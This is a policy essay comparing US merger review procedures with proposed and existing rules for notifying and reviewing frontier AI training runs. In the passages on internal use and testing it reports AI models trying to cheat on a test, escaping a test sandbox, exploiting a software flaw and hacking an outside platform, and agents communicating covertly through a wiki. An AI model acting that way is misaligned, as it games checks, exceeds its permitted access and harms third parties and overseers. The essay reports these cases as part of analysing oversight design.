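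Much of this difficulty comes from using one number to trigger both notification and the more expensive duties. The Commission could keep 10²⁵ as the notification threshold and apply the expensive duties only above a higher threshold that rises with the size of the largest runs. That would probably require the EU to amend the Act, since Article 51 ties notification and the other duties to the same classification. In the meantime, the Commission could achieve part of the same effect by quickly accepting rebuttals from developers whose models are clearly unremarkable.

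South Korea's government set its threshold by decree, so it can change the figure without going back to parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but it can only advise the legislature. It has to consider federal and international standards and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and it should prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. These criteria are sensible, and they would rule out a threshold based on a secret figure for the largest run.

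No government has yet changed a compute threshold while it was in force. The American executive order's thresholds ended with the order. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature acts on them in its next session, a new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. The largest training runs will be about five times bigger by then if the current trend continues.

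## From a merger filing to a decision

In the United States, most companies that report a merger wait the 30 days and close without objection, while a few dozen deals a year go through a much longer review. Cintas's attempt to buy UniFirst is one of the few that have reached a court.

Cintas and UniFirst are the country's largest suppliers of rented work uniforms. In March 2026, Cintas agreed to buy UniFirst for $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Cintas to Buy Uniform Maker UniFirst in $5.5 Billion Deal* (2026). The companies expected to close the deal in the second half of the year.

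### The first 30 days

If the FTC or the Department of Justice wants to look further into a filing, the two agencies agree on which of them will investigate. This step is called "clearance", a word lawyers also use for permission to close a deal. The investigating staff call customers and competitors and ask the merging companies for more documents, which the companies can refuse to provide at this stage.

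Nobody has to prove anything about competition at this stage. The companies must certify that their filings are truthful and complete, but the agency can open an investigation on suspicion alone. If it does nothing, the companies may close the deal when the waiting period ends. That period is only 15 days for bankruptcy sales and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares.

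Companies can ask the agencies to end the wait early. In fiscal year 2020 the agencies granted 861 of 1,133 such requests, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. They suspended the practice in February 2021, during a surge in filings, and granted only eight requests in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. During the suspension, companies with harmless deals often had to wait several weeks needlessly. The agencies resumed the practice in 2025 and granted 265 of that year's 911 requests.

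A buyer may also want the first stage to last longer. Cintas gave the FTC more time in May 2026, according to *Cintas Gives FTC More Time To Review $5.5B UniFirst Deal* (Perlman, 2026). Buyers usually do this by withdrawing the filing and submitting it again within two business days, which starts a new 30-day period without a second fee. They hope to answer the staff's questions in that time and avoid a longer investigation. This didn't work for Cintas, which received a second request on 11 June.

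### The second request

A second request extends the waiting period until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied with its demands for documents and data. In a cash tender offer, the extra period is 10 days and starts when the buyer complies.

The companies now have to do most of the work, searching their files and certifying that they have produced what the agency demanded. The agency still does not have to show that the merger is harmful. If it thinks the response is incomplete, it can ask a court to order compliance and extend the wait. But if the companies have complied and the agency does nothing for 30 days, they may complete the merger.

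Cintas and UniFirst certified compliance about two months before the FTC sued on 2 December, according to *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026). The statutory period would therefore have ended in early November. The companies had probably signed a timing agreement, in which they promise not to close for some time after complying. Companies accept these agreements because an agency that has run out of time may simply sue, and the extra weeks let them argue their case or negotiate a settlement.

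The Justice Department has been trying to shorten this stage. In July 2026 it introduced a new model timing agreement, which Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* describes as part of an effort to focus investigations on key issues early. It also began offering a narrower, "targeted" second request.

### Settlement, abandonment or court

In fiscal year 2025 the two agencies took action against 18 mergers. They sued to block five and reached formal settlements in another five. The companies restructured four deals after the Justice Department raised concerns, and abandoned the other four.

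A settlement often requires the companies to sell the part of the business where they compete. When Alimentation Couche-Tard bought a chain of petrol stations for $1.57 billion, for example, the FTC objected to the loss of competition in 35 local markets. The companies agreed to sell 35 stations to another operator, and the rest of the deal went ahead.

If the government and the companies can't agree, the government has to go to court. A lawsuit does not stop a merger by itself, so once the waiting period has ended, the government needs either a court order or a promise from the companies to wait. Cintas and UniFirst agreed to a temporary restraining order that prevents them from closing until the court rules, according to *Attorney General Ellison sues to block Cintas-UniFirst merger* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Minnesota and several other states joined the FTC's lawsuit.

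The government bears the burden of proof in court. Judges usually follow the approach in *United States v. Baker Hughes*, a 1990 appeals court decision. The government first shows that the merger is likely to harm competition, often because it would leave one company with a very large share of a market. The companies then offer contrary evidence, such as signs that new competitors could easily enter. If that evidence is good enough, the government has to persuade the judge on the evidence as a whole. In the uniform case, the FTC and the states allege that Cintas would control more than half of the market for national customers. Cintas says the deal is lawful.

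Until recently, the FTC usually asked a federal court only for a preliminary injunction, which requires less than full proof, and planned to hold the full trial before its own administrative judge. It is now moving to challenge mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. This puts it in much the same position as the Justice Department, which has always had to prove its merger cases to a federal judge.

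Companies can also change the deal after the government sues. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop GTCR, an investment firm, from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. GTCR already owned the next largest supplier. A&O Shearman recounts that GTCR didn't offer to sell part of its existing coatings business until late July, weeks after both sides had finished gathering evidence. The court considered the offer anyway, found that it fixed enough of the problem, and refused to block the merger. The FTC counts the case as a partial success because the sale would not have happened without the lawsuit.

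The agencies have since asked whether late offers like this should require a new filing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes the idea in its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* and argues that the agencies could instead allow for extra review time in their timing agreements. That would be less burdensome than a new filing for offers made during an investigation, but it would not have helped with GTCR's offer unless the agreement had also covered the lawsuit.

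### How many deals reach each stage

| | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reported | 1,637 | 2,006 |
| Deals investigated after clearance | 169 | 189 |
| Second requests | 48 | 41 |

The 18 enforcement actions in 2025 don't quite form a fourth row, because two involved deals the companies did not have to report and others began with filings from an earlier year. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Robinson gives a preliminary count of 2,555 reported deals. The final figure will probably be a little lower, since the 2025 count fell by 4.5% when the agencies finalised it.

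Many long investigations end without public explanation. The law firm Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report Vol 5* (2026) compares the 16 enforcement actions that the agencies reported in calendar year 2025 with an average of more than 52 second requests a year from 2021 to 2024. The agencies published statements about only a fraction of the investigations that closed. Some of the rest may have been false alarms, and in some, staff may have had doubts but too little evidence. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how well the agencies choose which deals to investigate.

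Price is a poor guide to which deals the agencies will investigate, except among the very largest. In 2025 they investigated 11% of reported deals between $100 million and $150 million, but only 4% of those between $200 million and $300 million. They investigated 10 of the 19 deals above $10 billion.

### Staff and fees

An agency with this caseload needs two kinds of staff. A small group of experienced readers can sort the 2,006 deals in 2025, about eight per working day. Each of the 41 second requests needs a team of lawyers and economists for months, and a lawsuit also needs a trial team.

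The number of filings changes much more than the number of long investigations. Reported deals more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to 3,520, while second requests rose only from 48 to 66. Most of the additional deals may have been harmless, or the agencies may not have had enough people to investigate more of them. The totals don't show which, but an agency planning for a merger boom would be unwise to assume the deals were harmless.

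Filing fees bring in enough money to cover all this work. A 2022 law made the fee scale steeper. For most of fiscal year 2025, the fee was $30,000 for a deal below $179.4 million and $2.39 million for one of $5.555 billion or more. Fees totaled $564 million that year, and more than a quarter came from the 66 deals in the highest band, about 3% of all deals. Under the old scale, the agencies would have collected about $310 million.

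The FTC spent $218 million on antitrust work that year and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division spent $244 million. The fees exceeded the two combined, although both figures include non-merger cases. Congress still decides how much the agencies may spend, so higher fee income does not automatically pay for more investigators. Fee income also falls when companies do fewer deals, but the agencies must still staff trials that began the year before.

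### Taking control too early

During the waiting period, the buyer may plan how to combine the two businesses, but it may not start running the one it is buying. Otherwise the companies could merge in practice while agency staff were still reading the filing. Lawyers call taking control early "gun jumping", and the maximum penalty is $53,088 a day, the same as for not filing.

In a recent case, Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy, another oil company, for $1.4 billion. Verdun had the same management as a third oil company, XCL Resources. According to the government, EP let Verdun and XCL take control of important parts of its daily operations before the deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, and a court entered the final judgment in February 2026. The penalty was 0.4% of the price, so it probably works better as a warning to lawyers than as a financial deterrent to a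 buyer in a hurry.

The agencies generally don't seek a penalty for a company's first accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly and gives an acceptable explanation. In fiscal year 2025 they received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed.

False or incomplete filings can cost far more. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued KKR, a private equity firm, alleging that it had altered some documents for its merger filings, withheld others, and failed to report some deals. The maximum penalty was over $650 million. In August 2026 KKR agreed to pay $250 million, which the department called the largest penalty ever for repeat HSR violations, according to Law360's *KKR To Pay 'Record' $250M To End DOJ Merger Notice Suit*. The settlement was still a proposal in early December. Large penalties for false filings make sense because staff have only 30 days to screen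 a deal and depend heavily on what the companies give them.

### The dispute over the form

How much information companies should have to give the agencies has long been disputed. The form hardly changed for more than forty years after 1978. In 2023 the FTC proposed 34 new categories of information, then cut them to about 20 after receiving hundreds of comments. All five commissioners approved the new form in October 2024, and it took effect on 10 February 2025.

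Companies now had to describe in writing where their products competed and whether either company supplied the other's rivals. They also had to explain their reasons for the deal, identify certain officers and directors, and search the files of the person leading the deal team. Under the old form, the agencies could request much of this only after deciding that a deal deserved a closer look.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in Texas. The HSR Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may be illegal, and the FTC argued that these words gave it broad discretion. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas read them as a limit in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). It relied on earlier decisions about power plant emissions and tracking devices on fishing boats, and held that the benefits of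 the new form had to "reasonably outweigh" its costs.

The government put the average time to complete a filing at 105 hours, compared with 37 for the old form. It valued each additional hour at $583:

68 hours × $583 × 3,515 filings = $139.3 million a year

The Chamber thought this was far too low. It had estimated that the longer 2023 proposal would add about 242 hours to a typical transaction, while the government estimated 107 hours per filing. If the government had underestimated the final form by the same proportion, the annual cost would be about $315 million. The court didn't settle the disagreement, because it found the benefits inadequate even against the lower cost estimate.

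The first of the two main benefits the FTC claimed was that the new form would catch harmful mergers that the old one missed. But its lawyers could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The FTC called this "an insanely lofty standard", and the court replied that the agency itself had claimed such mergers existed. The FTC had also cited the hospital study by Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum. According to the court, the agency had issued second requests for the mergers in that study that worried it, so the old form had already been enough to flag them.

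The second claimed benefit was that staff would spend less time chasing information. The court accepted that this would be useful but found the claim unsubstantiated. It also noted that about 92% of reported mergers never led to an investigation, yet every filer would have to complete the longer form. It therefore struck down the rule on 12 February 2026, also finding that the FTC had not properly explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives.

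The FTC appealed. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026), it argued that the Chamber had no right to sue and that the judge was wrong to demand an example of a merger that the new form would have stopped. The FTC has a point about the example, because an agency may never learn about the harmful mergers it overlooks. The additional cost per deal was also small, at about $79,000 for two filings, or 0.06% of the price of the smallest reportable deal at the time.

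The FTC could have produced better evidence. It said it had compared old filings with what investigators learned later, and had found that the filings lacked information that would have changed its decisions. It did not identify the mergers or the missing information. A published sample of past cases, with confidential details removed, would have let the court judge whether the new questions were useful.

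The evidence from the year in which companies used the new form is also inconclusive. Second requests fell from 59 in fiscal year 2024 to 41 in 2025. The FTC had promised fewer unnecessary investigations, so the drop could be a success, but the administration had also changed. ITIF makes a narrower, more persuasive criticism. Second requests almost always concern mergers between competitors, so asking every filer for detailed information about supply relationships was unlikely to be worth the cost.

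The appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal, and the old form returned on 19 March. Six days later the agencies asked the public how to improve the new form. They want to reduce the burden for plainly harmless deals while extending the filing rules elsewhere, according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review*. In May the court paused the appeal until 31 December at the government's request. The government's *Defendants Motion for Stay* (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for any proposed rule. None had appeared by early December, so the old form remains in use.

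The agencies' present aim seems better than either side's position in court. Two companies that sell competing products could answer extra questions at the start, while companies with no overlap or supply relationship could file a few pages. The agencies could still use a second request to get anything the short form missed. They could also record which answers led staff to open or close an investigation, to have evidence the next time somebody challenged the form.

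### What turns a notice into a review

Even a perfect form would achieve little if the agency had no power to act on it. Washington and Colorado now require some companies to send the state attorney general a copy of their federal merger filing, and California will do the same from 2027. A&O Shearman notes that these state laws have no waiting period of their own. A state official who sees a problem can investigate or sue, but depends on the federal waiting period for time to do so before the merger closes.

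The pause also needs a deadline, or an agency could stop a merger by leaving the file unread. The 30-day limit forces staff to decide which deals deserve their time. Such a short deadline works only because staff can issue a second request. Otherwise, after a month they would have to either sue on thin evidence or let a doubtful merger close.

The regulator also needs a legal test that the additional information can help it apply. Cintas and the FTC both know that the judge will ask whether the merger may substantially lessen competition, though they disagree about the answer. The FTC could therefore ask for documents about prices and rival bids, and Cintas could decide whether to settle or fight. If the law had required only a filing and a wait, the FTC would have had no grounds to stop the deal, whatever the documents showed.

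## From a training notice to a review

AI laws have copied merger law's filing requirement but mostly left out the waiting period, the deadline and the legal test that lead from a filing to a decision. Some of the reports they require are due before training starts, some when the developer releases the model, and others only after an accident.

### An American reporting rule that never took effect

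Executive Order 14110 of 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that were developing the largest models or intended to. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that companies had to tell the government about their planned training runs, security measures and safety test results.

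The department tested its questions in a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would have had to report any training run above the threshold that it had done or planned to do within six months. Officials would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would also have had to report in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new.

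Reports covering the next six months would have given officials early warning of most runs. But a company that decided in January to start training in February might not have reported until the run was under way, and no company would have had to wait for a reply. The department had not finalised the rule when the order ended in January 2025.

Belfield expected the notice to be a first step. Developers would later have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as some already do for rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. Belfield also proposed a separate "release gate", where the regulator would review independent test results before deciding whether the developer could release the model.

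### What a developer sends to Brussels

Of the rules in force, the EU's most resembles a merger filing. A developer that estimates before pretraining that its compute will exceed the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

The notice can be very short. The European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. The American merger form requires much more information.

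In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. It bears the burden of proving that the model is, or will be, less capable than the most advanced models. If it hasn't trained the model yet, it can submit test scores forecast from scaling laws. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to describe the model's design, its training data and methods, and the tools the model will be able to use.

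A promise of good safeguards is not enough. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and that the developer uses the safeguards to manage it. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so an argument that fails this year might succeed in two years for a model of the same size.

If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it sends the developer a draft decision. The developer can see the file and respond, and the Commission has to give reasons for its final decision. The guidelines set no deadline for any of these steps. Meanwhile, the developer may continue training but has to carry out all the duties that come with systemic risk, such as testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the parameters from theft. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end on the day it informs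 the developer. The developer has to notify again if the facts change substantially.

Under this procedure, a developer that thinks its model is unremarkable has to send the Commission a detailed description of it, while one training the world's most capable model can send two lines. The Commission could correct this by asking every developer for its forecast scores, its security measures and the date on which it expects staff to start using the model. Developers prepare most of this for their own planning, so the extra work would be small.

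The AI Act also has a gap in coverage, because a company that plans from the start to keep a model for its own staff could argue that it owes the Commission no notice. The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

### Enforcement since August 2026

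The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. In serious cases, it can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

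The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the developer.

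None of these is an explicit power to stop a training run, but the Commission can negotiate. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make those commitments legally binding. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets the two sides settle without a finding that anyone broke the law.

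The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described those questions in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers would prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored a model after release.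 More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

Virkkunen said that not every provider received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. The requests went mainly to companies outside those talks, so the list of recipients doesn't show which developers worry the Commission most.

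In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its AI agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but a Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen cites The Next Web's account that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly. On 11 September the spokesman said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency had begun testing two of the most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

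By mid-September this had not led to any reported fine or order. The publicly known steps began with incidents, missing paperwork or general questions about security, not with a notice about a particular training run. Six weeks is too soon to judge the notices, since the first stage of an American merger review takes about that long with one short extension.

### The people who would do the reviewing

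Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people in late July. According to Forkast, the office began recruiting 40 contract staff in August, which would bring its total to about 165. A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

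A shortage of experts adds to the problem of money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, as saying that the pool of European AI experts was very small and that many had moved to the United States for higher pay. The office does have outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a scientific adviser from Oxford and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

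Forty people can read every training notice the Commission is likely to receive. They could probably also investigate a few models closely at a time, much as the American merger agencies issue second requests for only about 2% of the deals reported to them. They could not test every model above the threshold before its release, which matters for the proposals in Congress.

### What the states require

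According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators turned from liability towards transparency after the veto of SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks explain how a company assesses and reduces risk in general, so a state official can read one without learning that a new training run is about to begin.

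| Law | Main reports and publications | Notice before a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model by the time of its release; serious incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration of large developers; safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | No, the state registers companies and not runs |
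| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two, with independent audits every year from 2028 | Apparently not |

In California, a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough run, because the definition covers computing power that it "intends to use". That status brings duties but does not require the company to announce the run. New York has opened its register before the law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Payper's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so officials will know which companies to contact. The Illinois audits, which Morrison Foerster describes as the first any state has required of these developers, could reveal after a run that a company had ignored its own framework.

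Incident reports come later still. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that California and New York mostly define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Both states also count a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, which might give officials some warning.

The most useful part of the state laws for this purpose is California's requirement that large developers summarize the risks from internal use of their models. They must send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. A summary could arrive well after staff had started using a new model, but the duty applies whether or not the company releases the model.

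The penalties are small compared with the EU's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine is a minor expense for a company that spends $70 million on a training run, so these laws probably depend more on publicity and the courts.

### Three proposals in Congress

Federal legislators have gone further than the states, but only in a proposal. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a long draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden some state laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggests that these could include the three on frontier developers.

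The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Six members from both parties introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* (Foundation for American Innovation) describes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. This version would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

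By December there were three main proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **FRONTIER Act** (Trahan's revised version). This is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.
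- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff). A developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for unintended actions of their models that harm others, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

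The MONITOR Act differs from merger control in what happens if the government does nothing. An overworked agency lets mergers through because they can go ahead once the waiting period ends, but it holds models back under a licensing system, where the developer has to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed release gate under CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, has real force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

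Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Congressional Research Service has described existing federal oversight as voluntary. Both descriptions can be true if companies do not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. A written law would at least specify what companies had to submit and how long the government could take to answer.

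The SAFE AI Act handles timing better, because an evaluator already stationed at the company could see a model's results during training and learn when staff start to use it. Evaluators who spend years in one company may come to share its outlook, as resident inspectors in other industries have, so the regulator would need to rotate them.

### Looking for the equivalent of closing

The waiting period for a merger ends just before the deal closes, so the agency can examine settled plans before any harm begins. In AI development, the best evidence becomes available after some of the harm is already possible.

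| Pause before | Evidence available | Cost of delay | Harm already possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans, forecasts, security measures, tests of earlier models | Low if the developer files early | None from this model |
| The end of training | Tests of unfinished versions | High, because chips may sit idle | Theft, accidents during testing |
| Internal use | Tests of the finished model | Moderate, because staff have to keep using an older model | Theft, accidents during testing |
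| Public release | All of these, plus experience from internal use | High, because the developer loses sales | Theft and anything the model can do inside the company |

**Before training**, an official has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and these are much less reliable for specific abilities, such as designing a pathogen, than for average performance. The official can usefully ask whether the developer's security would stop a thief and when the developer plans to test the model. A developer that can answer neither question is a good candidate for a delay, regardless of the model's eventual abilities.

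The end of training is hard to use as a legal trigger because developers save and test versions of a model throughout the run, add later stages of training, and may resume months afterwards. Pausing a run in the middle would waste the most money. It makes more sense to require tests at agreed points during the run, and a report if the results are worse than the developer predicted.

**Internal use** starts when a company's staff give the model real work, such as writing code, running experiments or helping to train the next model. They often give it access to the company's systems. By then the company has a finished model and can test it properly.

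**Public release** is when customers can first misuse the model, and it is the point that the MONITOR Act would regulate. If the developer publishes the parameters, it cannot undo the release, which makes this the event most like the closing of a merger. A developer that offers the model only through its own website can still withdraw it.

A review triggered by release misses every model a company keeps internal. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed their company's strongest models could be safely released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only, which would exempt them from such a review. Axios relied on insiders, some of whom thought the problem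 was fixable. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Testing can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, Stan reports, two OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test broke out of their secure test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them, OpenAI's flagship Sol, was not secret, but an unreleased model could have done the same, and a pause before internal use or before release would not have stopped it. The only earlier opportunity is before training, when an official could ask how the developer would isolate the model during tests.

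For most models, the start of internal use is probably the closest equivalent to closing a merger. A good rule would require a notice before training, with a short wait to check security and test plans, and a fuller review before internal use. A third check before release could be brief if little had changed and the developer did not plan to publish the parameters.

The rule would have to define internal use carefully. If it exempted "testing", a company could give the model to 3,000 engineers and call them all testers. Merger law has the same problem with buyers that take control of the target company during the waiting period. A workable definition might cover any model that does work the company relies on, or that can act on systems outside an isolated test environment. The second part would also cover some tests, which is reasonable after the Hugging Face incident.

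### One training run on the calendar

The model in the earlier example has 400 billion parameters, and its pretraining takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 66 days on 16,000 chips. Reinforcement learning takes another 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 13 days, so the developer would report a total of 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the notice. The developer settles this plan on 4 January 2027 and wants to start on 6 January.

| Step | EU rule | 30-day wait before training | 30-day wait before internal use |
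|---|---|---|---|
| Developer estimates compute | 4 January | 4 January | 4 January |
| Notice of the run | By 18 January | 4 January | By 18 January |
| Pretraining starts | 6 January | 4 February | 6 January |
| All training ends | 26 March | 24 April | 26 March |
| Staff start using the model | 29 March | 27 April | 29 April |
| Public release | 10 May | 8 June | 10 May |

Under the EU rule, the notice can arrive 12 days into pretraining. The Act requires notice "without delay", so the Commission would be entitled to ask why a developer that had its estimate on 4 January took the full two weeks. The developer never has to stop training. The Commission could use the 16 weeks between the notice and the release to ask questions, but if it did nothing the dates would not change.

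In this example, a wait before training delays everything by 29 days. If the chips sat idle and cost $2 an hour each to rent, the delay would cost about $22 million, more than a third of the $61 million cost of the run itself at the same price. Most developers could avoid this by using the chips for something else, or by filing on 6 December and starting on 6 January as planned. The AI Act's preamble notes that training large models takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance, so a month's notice shouldn't be difficult for most runs.

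In the last column, the developer sends its test results on 29 March and staff start using the model a month later. The developer can still release the model publicly on 10 May, because it can prepare for the release during the wait. But it loses a month of help from its best model and whatever its staff would have learned from using it.

The delay becomes serious if the authority can extend the wait, as in a merger second request. Suppose it asks for more information on 28 April, the developer needs 60 days to comply, and the authority then has another 30 days. Staff could not use the model until 28 July, four months after training ended. At the current rate, the largest training runs grow by about 70% in four months, so a model that was among the best in March might be ordinary by the end of the review. The authority should therefore extend the wait only for specific findings, such as a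 failed security test, and for less time than in merger control.

### Objections to a pause

Developers' first objection will be the delay, since a month matters more to a company in a close race than to two packaging manufacturers that want to merge. How much a waiting period slows developers depends largely on its design. It can overlap with work that the developer would do anyway, and the authority can end it early for harmless cases, as the American merger agencies do. If every developer above the threshold has to wait, no competitor within the regulator's reach gains an advantage, but developers elsewhere do, and no national law can prevent that.

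Delay by officials is a more realistic danger than the 30-day period itself. A small unit with a growing pile of notices may extend a review because nobody has read the file. The rule should let the developer proceed if the authority misses its deadline, at least before training, when a mistake can still be corrected later. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories and thinks the government could test their models itself. A small expert team could meet its deadlines with so few companies, but probably not if the threshold covered a hundred models a year.

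Companies also worry about trade secrets. A competitor could learn how ambitious the next model is from a compute estimate alone, and the Commission can ask for far more, including source code. The AI Act requires it to keep such information confidential, and the American merger agencies have handled companies' internal plans for almost fifty years. But a foreign intelligence service would have more reason to steal an AI regulator's files than most merger files. The authority should therefore collect as little as it can. Officials can test a model without a copy of its parameters, either on the developer's own machines or through the same kind of connection that customers use.

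The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe. The European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. A merger judge knows what question to ask and has a century of decisions to consult. An AI regulator with 30 days and no standard might approve everything, or block a model because one alarming test result reached the newspapers.

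This is less of a problem for a review before training, because checking security and test plans doesn't require a measure of safety. Before internal use, the authority could begin with the developer's own claims about the model. If the developer claims that its monitoring would catch a model trying to copy itself to another computer, an outside team can try to get past the monitoring. The test would give the authority a definite result to act on, though it would not prove the model safe. The law would also have to list the dangers that every developer must address, because otherwise a company could make only claims that were easy to support.

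While the tests remain uncertain, many cases will depend on who bears the burden of proof. A government could seldom prove danger within a month, and few developers could prove that a powerful model was safe. A possible compromise comes from American merger cases, where the government first shows that harm is likely and the companies then have to answer. An AI law could let a developer proceed unless tests found a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. If they did, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before anyone, including its own staff, used the model.

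## Reaching cases below the threshold

The review of a merger or an AI model begins with a notice, which nobody has to send for a case below the threshold. Since a lower threshold would also catch many harmless cases, authorities have mostly tried other methods. American agencies can sue over any merger, reported or not. A growing number of European authorities have a call-in power, which lets them order companies to file a merger below the normal threshold. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power over AI models.

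### Suing over an unreported merger

In June 2012 Bazaarvoice, which sold software that online shops use to collect and display customer reviews, bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews, for about $168 million. The deal exceeded the HSR threshold, then $68.2 million, but the companies didn't have to file, presumably because PowerReviews was too small for the size-of-person test. The Department of Justice sued in January 2013. A year later a federal judge ruled the merger illegal, relying heavily on documents in which the companies' executives looked forward to eliminating their main competitor.

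Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews, and in July 2014 it got $30 million for a company it had bought for $168 million two years earlier. The forced sale may explain part of the drop, and part of the original price may have been the value of removing a rival. But PowerReviews had also lost ground in those two years, and the settlement required Bazaarvoice to share its network for distributing reviews with the new owner.

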